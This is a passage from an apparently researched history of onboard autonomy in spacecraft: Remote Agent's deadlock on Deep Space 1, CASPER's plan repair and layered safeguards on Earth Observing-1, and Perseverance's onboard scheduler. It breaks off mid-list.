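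The deadlock had never occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground, although Havelund and colleagues had found an error with the same pattern in another part of the executive in 1997. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports about 3,000 earlier runs. If flight conditions had matched those runs, 3,000 successes would have put the risk below roughly one in 1,000 per run, with 95% confidence. Yet the deadlock appeared on the first flight. That may have been very bad luck, or the ground runs may have been a poor guide to flight. Bernard and colleagues list only 32 formal test runs on testbeds that used the real flight software, and the outcome of a race condition depends on exactly how a computer divides its time between programs.

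### Diagnosis at a distance

The controllers did not shut the agent down at once. According to Rayman, they saw that the spacecraft was safe and decided to do nothing that might destroy evidence of the cause. The deadlock had blocked the plan, but the executive could still accept simple commands from the ground. Controllers used these commands to query the agent's internal state, and some of the results provided clues.

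The agent's telemetry also helped because it included a packet for every significant event. From these packets, the team could see that the agent was still running and had not aborted the plan, and could rule out the possibility that only one command had failed. The display that tracked the plan's progress was less reliable. Its designers had not allowed for missing packets, and it sometimes showed the plan's progress incorrectly.

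Ground controllers sent the command that ended the run at 4:10 p.m., nine hours after the team noticed the problem, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). An appendix by Bernard and colleagues dates the end to 19 May, but JPL's total of 29 hours fits the earlier date. By the time the run ended, the team had the information it needed, and the blocked executive could not complete the remaining objectives. The team estimated that the experiment had achieved 70% of its goals.

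Rayman reports that a back-up command, which Remote Agent had issued when it started thrusting, shut down the engine. This was probably the thrust timer in the planner's model, which stopped the engine after a maximum time. The timer did not depend on the plan continuing, so the deadlock could not block it.

Remote Agent supplied good records and answered queries, but people worked out the cause of the bug. According to JPL's account, the software itself provided all the clues and even a list of possible reasons, which overstates its role. Livingstone's model covered the spacecraft's hardware but not the executive's tasks, so it could not have diagnosed a deadlock between those tasks.

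None of the automatic safeguards ended the run, because fault protection reacted to faults in the spacecraft, and the spacecraft had none. The team thought the executive and Livingstone were the parts best suited to critical phases such as entering orbit, yet the executive failed and stayed blocked for at least nine hours. The mission could tolerate this during a gentle ion burn in open space, but an orbit-insertion burn can be over in less than two hours.

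### A new scenario with the old code

By late Tuesday afternoon the team had identified the missing critical section and written a patch. Overnight, in about ten hours, they designed a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and tested it with the patch on a ground testbed. On Wednesday they proposed both to the Deep Space 1 project, which accepted the scenario but refused the patch.

The project decided against the patch because it had not been tested enough. The scenario was just as new, but it changed only the planner's goals. The planner would still build the plan with code and flight rules that had gone through months of tests. The patch would have changed the executive, which issued all of the agent's commands, and a mistake there could have caused a worse failure than the one the patch was meant to fix.

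The decision left a known bug on board. The team thought it very unlikely to recur in six hours because it had been so rare on the ground, though Tuesday's deadlock had somewhat weakened that argument. The project had better reasons to accept the risk: the new run was shorter, the spacecraft was healthy after the first deadlock, and a rehearsed procedure would still achieve most of the objectives if the bug recurred.

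Bernard and colleagues and Nayak and colleagues both report that the team never sent the patch. *Very Remote Debugging* gives a popular but different version, in which the team fixed the running code on the spacecraft and so allowed the experiments to finish.

Commanding by goals made the redesign faster. Nayak told JPL that the ground team would have needed days to write a new plan by hand. But that speed also depended on a few experts. Bernard and colleagues call writing the list of goals a "black art" that only one or two people on the team had mastered.

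### 21 May: a missing confirmation

The second run began on Friday morning and lasted about six hours. According to Rayman, the team simulated three faults. When an electronics unit appeared to fail, Remote Agent reset it. When a sensor gave a false reading, the agent correctly identified the fault as being in the sensor, not the device it was measuring. When a thruster appeared to be stuck closed, the agent changed the attitude control mode.

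A real problem occurred while the agent was starting the ion engine. Starting it took several commands, and the executive waited for confirmation of each before sending the next. The engine carried out one of the early commands, but the confirmation was lost somewhere between the flight software and the manager program. As a result, Remote Agent wrongly estimated that the engine was still in its previous state.

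Without the confirmation, the executive followed its procedure by no longer sending commands to the engine and continuing with the rest of the plan. The planned thrusting never took place. The deadlock did not recur, and controllers ended the run normally.

The team had known that the flight software did not repeat its monitor values periodically, so the agent had no second chance to receive one it had missed. Regular repeats would have prevented the error, but the team had considered them beyond the scope of the experiment. Bernard and colleagues still could not explain the loss when they wrote their report in 2000. The agent depended on a single route for information about the spacecraft because of the arrangement that made it easy to disconnect.

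The error did no harm because it left the engine off, and the agent had already shown on Monday and Tuesday that it could start the engine. The opposite error might have mattered more. For instance, if the agent's state estimate had shown the engine as idle while it was thrusting, the agent could have taken pictures, which a flight rule prohibited during thrusting.

### What "100% of objectives" covered

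JPL announced in June 1999 that Remote Agent had met all its objectives, and Bernard and colleagues and Nayak and colleagues reached the same verdict. The objectives were abilities to demonstrate, such as planning on board, rejecting goals that would not fit, recovering from a failed command and accepting changed goals from the ground. They did not require the agent to finish a scenario or to run for a set time without help. The verdict is fair on those terms, though one objective is less clear. The agent was supposed to execute a plan made on the ground, and the cancelled 12-hour run was meant to demonstrate this. Bernard and colleagues count that objective as met but don't describe when it happened.

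The flight provided solid evidence that Remote Agent worked in ordinary operation. Its planner, running on a slow spacecraft computer, made usable plans from a few goals, and its executive carried them out by turning the spacecraft, taking photographs and starting the engine. In the first run this lasted less than 20 hours, since JPL's figure of 29 hours includes at least nine when the plan was blocked.

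The evidence about faults is narrower. As with the stuck camera, the team had chosen all four simulated faults in advance, along with which readings to falsify. Real faults may produce less tidy symptoms, but the planner's objective was only to replan after a "simulated failure".

The unplanned problems came instead from a different data file, a programming error and a lost message, and no hardware failed. The planner handled the file without difficulty. The programming error caused a deadlock from which the executive could not recover, so people had to end the run. After the lost message, the agent carried on safely with a wrong state estimate that it could not correct.

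Some of the success came from good design, including the back-up command that stopped the engine and the command interface that kept working during the deadlock. Luck also helped, because the deadlock happened during a quiet cruise with enough of the week left for another attempt, and the lost message was about an engine start that the experiment no longer needed.

People involved in the project disagreed about its effect on later missions. Nayak and colleagues believed in 1999 that it had made NASA more willing to use highly autonomous systems on its missions. Garret (2012), one of the programmers, called it a technological success but "a political disaster" in a talk titled *The Remote Agent Experiment*, saying it had failed to open the way for autonomous missions. Garret said no other interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control by the time of the talk. NASA's next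 major trial of onboard planning took place on a satellite in Earth orbit.

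## How CASPER repaired plans on Earth Observing-1

NASA launched Earth Observing-1 in November 2000 to test new cameras from an orbit 705 kilometres up. By January 2002 the satellite had met its goals and begun an extended mission. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues point out in *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* that its managers could therefore accept more risk than those of a new spacecraft. JPL and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center used this opportunity to fly the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, which had three main parts. Detectors searched new images for events such as eruptions and floods, CASPER fitted follow-up images into the plan, and an executive named SCL turned the plan into commands.

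Remote Agent planned in batches, one period at a time. CASPER kept a single plan and continually revised it.

### Repairing one conflict at a time

A conflict is any point at which the plan breaks a constraint, such as two activities that together need more power than the satellite has. CASPER's method, iterative repair, starts from a plan that may contain many conflicts and removes them one by one. In simplified form:

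```
while the planner is running:
    read the satellite's latest state and any new goals
    project the effects of the plan forward in time
    list the conflicts
    while conflicts remain and time remains:
        pick one conflict
        list the changes that might remove it
            (move, add, delete or reassign an activity)
        choose one change by rule of thumb and make it
        project the plan again and update the list
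    pass activities that are about to start to the executive
```

CASPER could reassign an activity to a different resource, such as another antenna. It could also expand a goal into detailed steps, or collapse those steps back into the goal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the satellite's recorder holds 40 gigabits and that 25 are in use at 10:00. Each image takes up 5 gigabits. The plan includes three images before the next downlink (transmission of data to Earth), and a detector now triggers a request for a fourth, of an erupting volcano.

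| Time | Activity | Priority | Recorder with all four images | Recorder after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | Image of a glacier | Medium | 30 | 30 |
| 12:00 | Image of a flooded river | High | 35 | 35 |
| 13:30 | Image of a forest | Low | 40 | 35 (image deleted) |
| 15:00 | Image of the volcano | High | 45 | 40 |
| 16:30 | Downlink | | 0 | 0 |

The projected 45 gigabits at 15:00 exceeds the recorder's capacity. CASPER cannot move the volcano image to after the downlink because the satellite will not pass over the volcano again that day. No ground station is free for an earlier downlink, and there is no second recorder to store the image. Deleting any of the earlier images would resolve the conflict, so CASPER follows its rule of thumb and deletes the forest image, which has the lowest priority. It also removes the turn towards the forest from the plan. The new projection peaks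 at 40 gigabits, so no conflict remains. If a ground station becomes free before 13:30, CASPER can restore the forest image.

The actual recorder on Earth Observing-1 held 45 gigabits, or about nine images, according to *Mission Operations with Autonomy* by Rabideau, Chien and colleagues. Besides deletion, CASPER could deal with a full recorder by moving an observation to another time, as in an example from *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* by Tran, Chien and colleagues.

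Iterative repair is a local search, meaning it tries small changes to the current plan rather than systematically searching every possible plan. It can miss a solution that exists, and a change that removes one conflict may create another. But it always has a complete plan to work from, even when time runs out. On Earth Observing-1, CASPER could also usually resolve a conflict between observations by dropping one of the observations.

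### Planning while the plan runs

In *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling*, Chien, Knight and colleagues (2000) argued for continuous planning so that a spacecraft could update its plan during execution, such as when an activity finishes late or uses more of a resource than expected. Such deviations happened often on Earth Observing-1. The instruments sometimes recorded for several seconds too long and filled more of the recorder than planned. CASPER then replaced its estimate of free memory with the measured value and repaired the plan if a later image no longer fitted.

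CASPER's plans had definite start times, so it had to move activities when something ran late, whereas Remote Agent's plans gave ranges of times and could absorb small delays. The more important difference was in recovering from a serious failure, when Remote Agent had to idle while it replanned. CASPER was not fast either, but it could revise the later part of the plan while SCL carried out the earlier part.

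The commit window exists because of that overlap. Time passes during a repair, so without some protection CASPER might move an activity that was already starting. SCL would then be sending commands for one plan while CASPER worked on another. The planner therefore cannot change activities that are about to start, and on Earth Observing-1 CASPER handed them to SCL. Beyond the window, CASPER could expand goals into detailed activities, delete goals to resolve conflicts and restore deleted goals if there was room.

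A longer window gives the planner more time to finish but delays the response to new events. JPL later considered adjusting the window on the Perseverance rover to the planner's expected running time. JPL kept a fixed window because the gain did not justify more complex flight software, according to Chien (2025) in *Trusted AI on Mars*.

The commit window did not solve every timing problem. To switch on an instrument at 10:00, SCL had to send the command slightly early because the equipment took time to respond. If the instrument came on before 10:00, CASPER added its measured power use to the use already predicted from 10:00 onwards. The plan then appeared to run short of power later in the day, and CASPER could delete activities to fix a shortage that would vanish at 10:00. Operator commands caused a similar problem because CASPER registered their effects as unexplained changes. Chien and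 colleagues thought it best to suppress CASPER's response in such cases.

### From a detection to a new image

On 7 May 2004 the satellite photographed Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, and the software arranged a second look without human help. Chien and colleagues give the times:

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:40 | The satellite photographs Erebus |
| 13:50 to 14:18 | The software copies part of the image from the recorder into working memory |
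| 14:18 to 14:47 | A detector finds increased heat |
| 14:47 to 15:03 | CASPER schedules a second image and drops one of Stromboli, a volcano in Italy |
| 15:58 | The satellite sends a summary at its first ground contact |
| 20:10 | The satellite photographs Erebus again |

The second image came six and a half hours after the first. Normally, scientists waited 7 to 14 days for the data, and operators planned observations 5 to 12 days ahead, for a total of 12 to 26 days. Operators could speed up the process by hand for an important target, but this took a lot of work.

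The detectors were simple. The satellite's Hyperion instrument recorded 220 spectral bands, but the onboard software could use only 12, and it used six of those to detect clouds. The volcano detector compared the number of hot pixels with the number in an earlier image. A flood detector did the same for land and water, though cloud or heavy smoke could make it fail. For lakes, the software calculated the ratio of ice to ice and water combined to tell whether they were freezing or thawing.

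If an image was mostly cloud or showed no new lava, the software could also delete it and request the next target on the list. During the first trials of the cloud detector, CASPER scheduled a dummy activity in place of the deletion so that scientists could check the detector's result against the full image.

### Who set the targets, priorities and thresholds

People, not CASPER, decided what was worth photographing. The US Geological Survey collected requests from its own staff, the mission's scientists and paying customers. Its representative met the science and engineering teams every week to settle the list. According to Rabideau and colleagues, an image's priority depended on who had asked for it, whether anyone had paid and whether it would capture a short-lived event.

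The experiment's scientists decided which detector to run on which image and set most of the early thresholds by visually inspecting Hyperion images. Later the team used a learning program on the ground to train some detectors from labelled examples, which replaced part of the experts' work.

The ground team also calculated when the satellite would pass over each target and how far it would have to turn, and uploaded the results as a table. The engineers could make the satellite return to pointing straight down after every image. Each turn then started from the same position, so CASPER could reorder images without new calculations, but the satellite moved more than necessary.

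According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, the ground also had to upload the follow-up image, known as the response scene, before the detector ran. In the Erebus case, therefore, the software decided whether to look again and what to give up, but it did not come up with the target itself. This is a limited form of adding a goal on the ladder of authority.

The scientists would have liked to request more images after a detection, such as on each of the next five passes or on every pass until the eruption ended. One obstacle was that orbit predictions made two weeks ahead could be wrong by a couple of seconds, and taking an image lasted only eight seconds. The other was that ground stations had to be booked at the weekly meeting, before anyone knew what a detector would find.

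### What the flight computer allowed

The experiment ran on a 12-megahertz processor that executed about 8 million instructions a second. CASPER, SCL and the detectors shared half of that capacity. A desktop computer at the time executed 2 to 3 billion instructions a second.

Memory was just as limited. A week's work included about 100 observations, which broke down into some 7,800 activities. Planning them all in detail would have taken 224 megabytes, but CASPER had only 32, according to Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005) in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*. CASPER therefore kept only an outline of the week. It filled in the details about six hours ahead, which took around 16 megabytes, and erased activities once they were over.

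CASPER came from ASPEN, a ground-based planner that could search by backtracking and improve a plan according to preferences that mission planners had defined. Tran and colleagues removed both features for the flight, so CASPER's plans met the constraints but were not necessarily the best available. CASPER's model of the satellite included only a handful of resources, because each one added to the work of repair.

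The radio link could carry about 300 kilobytes a day to the spacecraft, so the 9 megabytes of software would have taken a month to send. Compression reduced this to about five days.

CASPER sent a report on its own condition to the ground about every minute, with 248 bytes available for each. The report recorded which conflict CASPER had picked and what it had changed, but not the alternatives. Engineers could replay the decisions on the ground if they could recreate the planner's starting conditions. A mismatched file had spoiled this kind of comparison on Deep Space 1.

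### The record to 2017

The formal test consisted of 20 successful trials between January and May 2004, five each of taking an image, sending data to Earth, selecting data and retargeting. The experiment became the satellite's main operating system in November 2004 and kept that role until the mission ended in 2017, whereas Remote Agent had controlled its spacecraft for less than two days. The satellite took 67,104 images under the experiment's control, by JPL's count.

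By the same totals, the satellite seldom changed its plan because of something in its own images. It ran 1,470 science scenarios, in which a detector examined an image, and 257 of them (17%) produced a detection. There was about one detection for every 260 images.

Alerts from outside the satellite produced far more images. JPL linked Earth Observing-1 to other spacecraft and ground instruments in a network it named the Sensorweb, which accounted for 5,971 images. If another satellite detected a hot spot, computers could request a picture from Earth Observing-1 with nobody involved. JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* reports that more than 35% of the volcano images obtained this way contained active heat, over 100 times the rate of routine monitoring. Because these requests came from outside the satellite, they are evidence for fast automated operations more than for onboard judgement.

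The savings from onboard automation are also hard to separate from those of ground automation. The annual cost of operations fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million between the 2005 and 2006 budgets, and JPL credits the software with about half of the saving. Much of the benefit came from also using the planner on the ground, where operators had previously resolved conflicts by hand. When two ground stations that normally handled over half the contacts failed, the team could produce new schedules within hours. Later, a better model of how Hyperion heated up let the ground planner fit in 33% more images, with no change in what the satellite could decide.

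JPL's best-known figure is a hundredfold increase in scientific return for each unit of data sent to Earth. In the cases behind it, the satellite collected 97,350 megabytes and transmitted 837, a reduction by a factor of 116. This is an advantage on a slow link, and it would matter more at Jupiter than in Earth orbit. But the figure measures how much data the satellite left out, which equals a gain in science only if the omitted data were worthless. The validation report values the improvement at $21.6 million a year by taking the price of ordinary images and assuming ten times the return, although no customer had offered to pay that.

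The gain in speed is the best-supported benefit, because the time of each step is known for Erebus. The software had about 25 anomalies by July 2005, four of which resulted in lost images.

### Later planners in Earth orbit

CASPER flew again on IPEX, a ten-centimetre cube-shaped satellite that operated from December 2013 to January 2015. Requests still came from the ground, but CASPER scheduled when to take and process pictures and could revise the schedule to suit the available power, storage, processor time and radio capacity.

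JPL then prepared a different program, MEXEC, for its small space telescope ASTERIA. MEXEC combines a scheduler with an executive. Operators give it tasks and specify the conditions each task needs and the effects it will have. The software decides when to run the tasks and reschedules if a condition fails. ASTERIA stopped responding in December 2019, and MEXEC has far less flight experience than CASPER.

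Faster processors let more recent satellites retarget more quickly. When the companies Ubotica and Open Cosmos announced CogniSAT-6, they promised that it would aim at areas of interest identified in orbit without intervention from the ground, according to Satellite Evolution's *Ubotica and Open Cosmos agree to launch AI-centric satellite* (2022). In July 2025, JPL used the satellite to test what it calls dynamic targeting. The satellite tilted to photograph the area ahead, software checked the picture for clouds, and the satellite then either photographed the ground below or skipped it. This took less than 90 seconds, whereas Earth Observing-1 had needed 83 minutes to get from the first Erebus image to a revised plan. The software also had much narrower authority, because it only decided whether to take the next picture.

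Dynamic targeting is part of FAME, a larger JPL demonstration with first flights in autumn 2024 and up to 50 spacecraft and other assets over three years. According to Chien, FAME is also meant to test whether one satellite's detection can prompt another to observe, and whether several satellites can divide a set of requests among themselves.

News reports do not always distinguish recognition from replanning. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) describes onboard identification of the contents of satellite images, which changes the plan only if other software is allowed to act on it. Scheduling is a wider power. *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (SatNews, 2026) reports that Ubotica demonstrated it on board a maritime surveillance satellite in November 2026. This is closer to CASPER's job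 because a scheduler decides when each observation happens and which ones take priority.

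## How lower layers could refuse the planner on Earth Observing-1

CASPER could change Earth Observing-1's plan without approval, but it could not operate the hardware directly. Every activity it planned had to pass through the SCL executive, a software bridge, and the satellite's original flight software, any of which could block it. These layers were effective at blocking commands, including some harmless ones, but they did not help when CASPER wrongly left something out of the plan.

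### The path of a command

CASPER's model was the first check on the command that switched on the Hyperion instrument for an image. Once the image was in the plan and its start time was near, CASPER committed the activity to SCL.

SCL expanded the activity into individual commands. Unlike CASPER, it generally had no forecast, so it checked each command's prerequisites against the satellite's present state. *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, by Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, lists enough electrical power and enough battery energy among these prerequisites. SCL then checked that the command had arrived and, after a set delay, that it had taken effect. If an important command failed, SCL usually repeated it. If it still failed, the expected change never appeared in SCL's database, and CASPER, which monitored the database, could replan.

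The command then reached the Autonomy Flight Software Bridge, which translated SCL's messages into flight software commands. All commands from the autonomy software took this route, so operators could block them all there (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004, *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*). They could also use the bridge to shut down part or all of the autonomy software. Remote Agent's manager program had played a similar role on Deep Space 1.

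The flight software handled the command as if an operator had sent it during a contact. Its fault protection could reject a dangerous command from any source, including the ground. It could also act by itself. It would abort a turn if a command pointed the instruments at the Sun, and if power ran dangerously low, it would switch off the instruments and turn the satellite to collect as much sunlight as possible. Tran and colleagues warn that this protection was not foolproof, so the team did not want to depend on it.

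The satellite had two processors of the same type. The autonomy software ran on the one in the data recorder, so a crash there would leave the main computer running. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues count this as an extra safeguard in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*.

In practice, SCL checked less than its designers had intended. Sherwood and colleagues report that SCL originally contained a much larger set of safety constraints. Tests showed that slow telemetry and a busy processor were delaying urgent commands, so instruments came on late and stayed on too long. The team therefore simplified the model. JPL's validation report adds that the team omitted several checks for time-critical commands. SCL sent those commands much as an ordinary sequence would.

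### Safeguards against two hazards

Before the flight, specialists in each of the satellite's subsystems studied the commands that the new software could issue and listed the ways it might do harm. They considered more than 80 such hazards (Chien 2022, *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*). For each one, they looked for safeguards in the operators' procedures, CASPER, SCL and the flight software. The team built every safeguard it could with reasonable effort.

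One hazard was an instrument overheating because it stayed on too long. Hyperion could stay on for at most 19 minutes, and the satellite's other main camera, the Advanced Land Imager, for 60. Operators checked that an "off" command followed every "on" command within the limit. CASPER's model treated the two commands as parts of one activity, with a maximum time between them. SCL timed the instrument independently of the plan and switched it off if the limit passed. As a last resort, fault protection would shut the instrument down. Hyperion's fault protection monitored its temperature, so it could also respond to overheating from other causes.

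Another hazard was sunlight entering an instrument through its open cover. Operators verified the satellite's orientation for every period when the covers were open. CASPER could plan turns only for times when the covers were closed, and SCL blocked any turn while they were open. If the satellite still pointed near the Sun with the covers open, fault protection would put it into safe mode.

CASPER's safeguards worked only if its plan was sound. Fault protection responded to the satellite's measured condition, so it needed no information about the plan.

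### Four anomalies in flight

Tran and colleagues describe four anomalies, the operators' term for unexpected events. None of them damaged the satellite.

On 1 April 2004 the team tested the analysis of an image of Prudhoe Bay in Alaska. The software had to photograph the bay, copy part of the image from the recorder into working memory, and run two classifiers on it. The first, for ice, snow, water and land, was due immediately after the copying, and the second, for clouds, an hour later. The copying succeeded, but a bug in the flight software's time code made SCL stop waiting for the confirmation too early. SCL's database therefore recorded a failure, and CASPER concluded that both classifiers lacked their input. CASPER had already committed the first classifier and could not withdraw it, but SCL's prerequisite check stopped it from running. CASPER then deleted the second from the plan.

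The test failed because the satellite did no image analysis that day, although the image was ready for the classifiers. The case shows that SCL could stop an activity when CASPER was too late to withdraw it, and Tran and colleagues present it as proof that the layers kept the system safe. But both programs were acting on the same false record. Tran and colleagues suggest checking several database records before treating such a step as failed.

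The next case, on 15 July 2004 (14 July in JPL's report), came from a rule that could not be satisfied. The plan was to send all stored images to Earth and then clear the recorder. SCL's model allowed the transmitter to be switched on only if its voltage and current were at the right level, but those readings were valid only once it was on. SCL therefore blocked the downlink even though the equipment was healthy. It also blocked the command to clear the recorder, because another rule required a successful downlink first. Operators noticed the warnings during the contact, started the transmission by hand and received the data.

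The rule about clearing the recorder was correct, and it protected images that the faulty rule had kept on board. Testing had missed the fault because the ground testbed had no real transceiver (a combined transmitter and receiver), and its simulation always supplied readings for a transceiver that was already on. The team removed the voltage and current rule.

On 31 January 2005 the satellite did not begin a scheduled contact. Several hours earlier, operators had manually switched on the transceiver for an unscheduled contact. CASPER received the correct information that the transceiver was on and projected that state forward to the next scheduled contact. Its model allowed the transceiver to change only from off to on or from on to off, so switching it on when it was already on counted as a conflict. CASPER resolved the conflict by deleting the scheduled contact.

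The operators switched the transceiver off at the end of their session, and the conflict disappeared. CASPER did not restore the contact, because adding it so close to its start time was risky. The team solved this by removing the rule about changes of state, after judging that its removal posed no risk to the spacecraft. They considered having CASPER put off resolving a conflict until it had to, but that method was still experimental, and they did not use it on the satellite.

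The last of the four, on 26 February 2005, was a false alarm while the spacecraft was imaging Peru. The Advanced Land Imager's cover closed when SCL commanded it to, but a sudden rise in processor load kept SCL from processing the new reading in time. SCL therefore treated the command as failed and sent it again, which was harmless because the cover was already closed. The cause of the rise was still under investigation when Tran and colleagues wrote their account. They proposed checking more than one reading, as was possible with Hyperion's cover, which had one sensor for whether it was open or closed and another for how far it had opened.

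### What refusals cost and what they missed

Tran and colleagues say that errors in the models of CASPER and SCL were the most common type of anomaly. JPL's report repeats this, but its appendix describes 14 of about 25 anomalies and labels six as software errors, five as model errors and three as operator errors. The labels are debatable, since JPL classifies the lost contact of January 2005 as a model error even though the error surfaced only after operators took an unplanned action. Chien later described most of the anomalies as systems engineering problems that showed up in software, which fits the cases better than any single label.

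Refusing a command was usually safe for the satellite, but it could mean losing an image analysis or, without the operators' help, a downlink. The lower layers could reject a bad command but could not detect that a needed one was missing. When CASPER deleted the January contact, SCL and the fault protection therefore had no command to refuse.

This blind spot caused a greater loss on 21 February 2005. While resolving an overlap between two images, CASPER put the satellite into an abnormal state that it could not correct automatically. That state conflicted with every later image, so CASPER kept deleting them, and the mission lost 11 images. People discovered the problem when expected images failed to arrive. JPL considered adding a program to detect when the satellite had been in an abnormal state for too long and request a recovery from CASPER. It decided that this would change the system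 too much and patched the scheduling algorithm instead.

Slow data could also make a check too lenient. SCL had a rule against stopping the recorder while the instruments were still collecting data. In a calibration that the team analysed in August 2004, the two stop commands were so close together that SCL's database had not yet updated, and SCL stopped the recorder a couple of seconds too early. The team changed CASPER's model to leave more time between the commands.

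Two of the four anomalies ended with the removal of a constraint, and an earlier one led engineers to weaken a fault response. In November 2003 the recorder switched off near the end of an image. The autonomy software had kept the processor so busy that a routine memory task went more than eight seconds without running, which triggered the shutdown. This response was not in the available documentation, and engineers found it only by reading the code. Chien and colleagues report that a patch made the software log an error instead of switching off the recorder.

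Each of these changes was justified, because the memory task could safely wait and the two constraints were wrong. But operators who adjust safeguards this way learn mostly about the ones that are too strict, because a false refusal loses data and attracts attention. They may not notice a missing constraint until it is needed.

### How independent the layers were

JPL describes the safety checks as triply redundant, but redundancy helps less when the checks fail for the same reasons. In an invented example, two checks each miss one dangerous command in 100. If the misses are independent, both checks miss one dangerous command in 10,000. If half of each check's misses come from a shared mistake, both miss about one in 200.

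The same team built the CASPER and SCL models from the same operations documents, and Cichy and colleagues say that the models included many of the same constraints. The team also generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. If an activity in that model required a certain state or resource, a program wrote the matching SCL check. This kept the two consistent, but it also copied any mistake in CASPER's model into SCL's checks.

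In an example from Cichy and colleagues, the text says that Hyperion's cover must be open for a calibration, but the accompanying CASPER model requires it to be closed, and so does the SCL check derived from that model. This may only be a slip in the paper, but a check derived from the model could not reveal whether the model was right.

The two programs also relied on the same telemetry, which reached CASPER through SCL's database, so one false entry about Prudhoe Bay affected both.

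A copied check is still useful because the satellite's state can change after CASPER plans, and because CASPER can make a mistake even with a correct model. On 19 June 2005, another conflict between overlapping images led CASPER to commit an activity that opened the instrument covers without the one that closed them. It then sent SCL a command to turn the satellite back towards Earth. SCL detected the open covers and closed them before making the turn. This is the best evidence in the flight record that a lower layer could correct the planner, and it involved a hazard the specialists had analysed in advance.

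The original fault protection was more independent because it predated the autonomy software and had gone through its own tests. But the modellers also consulted its documentation when they wrote their constraints, reasoning that acceptable operations should never trigger it. An incorrect limit in those documents could therefore end up in all three layers.

Sherwood and colleagues considered the separate models for CASPER and SCL a drawback because a single model would have been easier to validate. They were right about validation, but with a single model, both programs would have shared every modelling error.

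### A diagnosis system without authority

In September 2004, NASA uploaded a third model to the satellite with Livingstone 2, the successor to Remote Agent's diagnosis module. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center had built the model with help from the satellite's engineers. It covered the two cameras and the data recorder, according to Hayden, Sweet and Christa in *Livingstone Model-Based Diagnosis of Earth Observing One*.

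Livingstone 2 extended the original Livingstone so that it could follow several explanations at once. For example, if both position indicators on the Advanced Land Imager's cover read "closed" when the cover should have been open, the software listed a stuck cover first and a failure of both indicators second.

On the ground testbed most like the satellite, Livingstone 2 gave correct results in 16 of 17 scenarios, 15 of which contained a simulated fault. In the scenario it got wrong, part of the camera failed to switch on. The next command was to switch that part off, and it came before telemetry could show the failure, so Livingstone 2 found nothing wrong. Like CASPER, Livingstone 2 depended on telemetry that came through SCL.

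In orbit, Livingstone 2 detected simulated faults and traced them to their causes, as Hayden, Sweet and Shulman (2005) report in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*. Unlike the original Livingstone, it had no part in recovery. It could report a fault to the ground, but it could not block a command, recommend a repair or ask CASPER for a new plan. Hayden and colleagues had a long-term aim of passing its diagnoses to the planner or executive, and Chien confirms that the mission never used Livingstone 2 operationally.

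It would have helped little with the four anomalies in any case, because it was not operating when they occurred and its model did not cover CASPER or SCL.

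## How Perseverance reschedules within limits set on the ground

The Perseverance rover followed fixed plans for its first two and a half years on Mars. On 5 October 2023, JPL put a program called the Onboard Planner in charge of the rover's daily schedule. The program chooses when the rover wakes, warms its equipment, starts each activity and goes back to sleep. Its authority is narrower than CASPER's was on Earth Observing-1, because it can schedule only activities ground controllers have listed and cannot request a follow-up observation after a discovery.

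Under the old method, a master sequence fixed the times and order of activities, heating and naps, with cautious allowances for time and energy. Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust* reports that activities on the Curiosity rover took, on average, 28% less time than allotted. The unused time also wastes energy, because an awake rover drains its battery faster than its nuclear generator can recharge it.

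### What the ground sends

Operators now send a plan file with up to 100 activities. Each activity starts a prepared command sequence, such as a drive or a set of pictures. The planner can start or stop the sequence but cannot rewrite it. For each activity, the file specifies:

- the range of times in which it may run
- its expected duration and energy use
- its priority, and whether it is mandatory or optional
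- the heating it needs
- its dependencies on other activities

The operators also set a minimum battery charge for the whole plan and the charge that must remain when the next plan takes over.

Dependencies control what happens after a failure. Suppose a set of pictures depends on a drive. If the pictures require the drive to have "completed with success", a failed drive cancels them. If they require only that the drive has "finished", the rover takes them even if the drive failed or ran out of time. Under a looser rule, "finished or not scheduled", the rover can also take the pictures when the planner found no room for the drive, but it still cannot take them before the drive. Parjan and Gaines explain that this rule stops one dropped activity from cancelling everything after it.

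The ground team once considered simulating every way a sol might unfold. In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) report that the team now simulates only the most likely course and deals with problems as they arise. They argue that daylight, heating needs and shared equipment leave few realistic alternatives. The team also does not allow plans that branch into different kinds of day, such as a plan under which the rover might either drive or drill.

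### A scheduler that never backtracks

The scheduler takes activities in order of priority. For each one, it starts with the permitted time range and removes any times that would violate a dependency, draw too much power at once or drain the battery too far. It then places the activity in one of the remaining slots. It does not consider what later activities will need or move activities it has already placed.

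Perseverance's scheduler can leave out an activity that would have fit, because it doesn't undo earlier choices. In a hypothetical example, a high-priority panorama takes an hour and may start at any time from 12:00 to 13:00. A lower-priority measurement needs the same mast and can run only from 12:00 to 13:00. The scheduler puts the panorama at 12:00 and finds no room for the measurement. Remote Agent's planner could have moved the panorama to 13:00 to make room. On Perseverance, operators have to foresee the clash and restrict the panorama to the later time. Hazelrig and colleagues tell operators to expect activities to start as early as allowed nine times out of ten, even when a later start would save energy.

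In return, the scheduler is fast. During its first year it took six seconds on average to produce a schedule, according to Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, on a 133-megahertz processor that it shares with about 90 other software tasks. Remote Agent had needed at least 50 minutes on a slower computer. JPL limits the work further by letting the scheduler consider only some activities at a time. The rest wait in a queue until completed activities make room. The scheduler also treats temperatures as constant within blocks of about ten minutes, so it has fewer possible heating times to compare. Engineers showed in advance that every run must end.

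The planner makes a new schedule in any of these cases:

- a new plan takes effect
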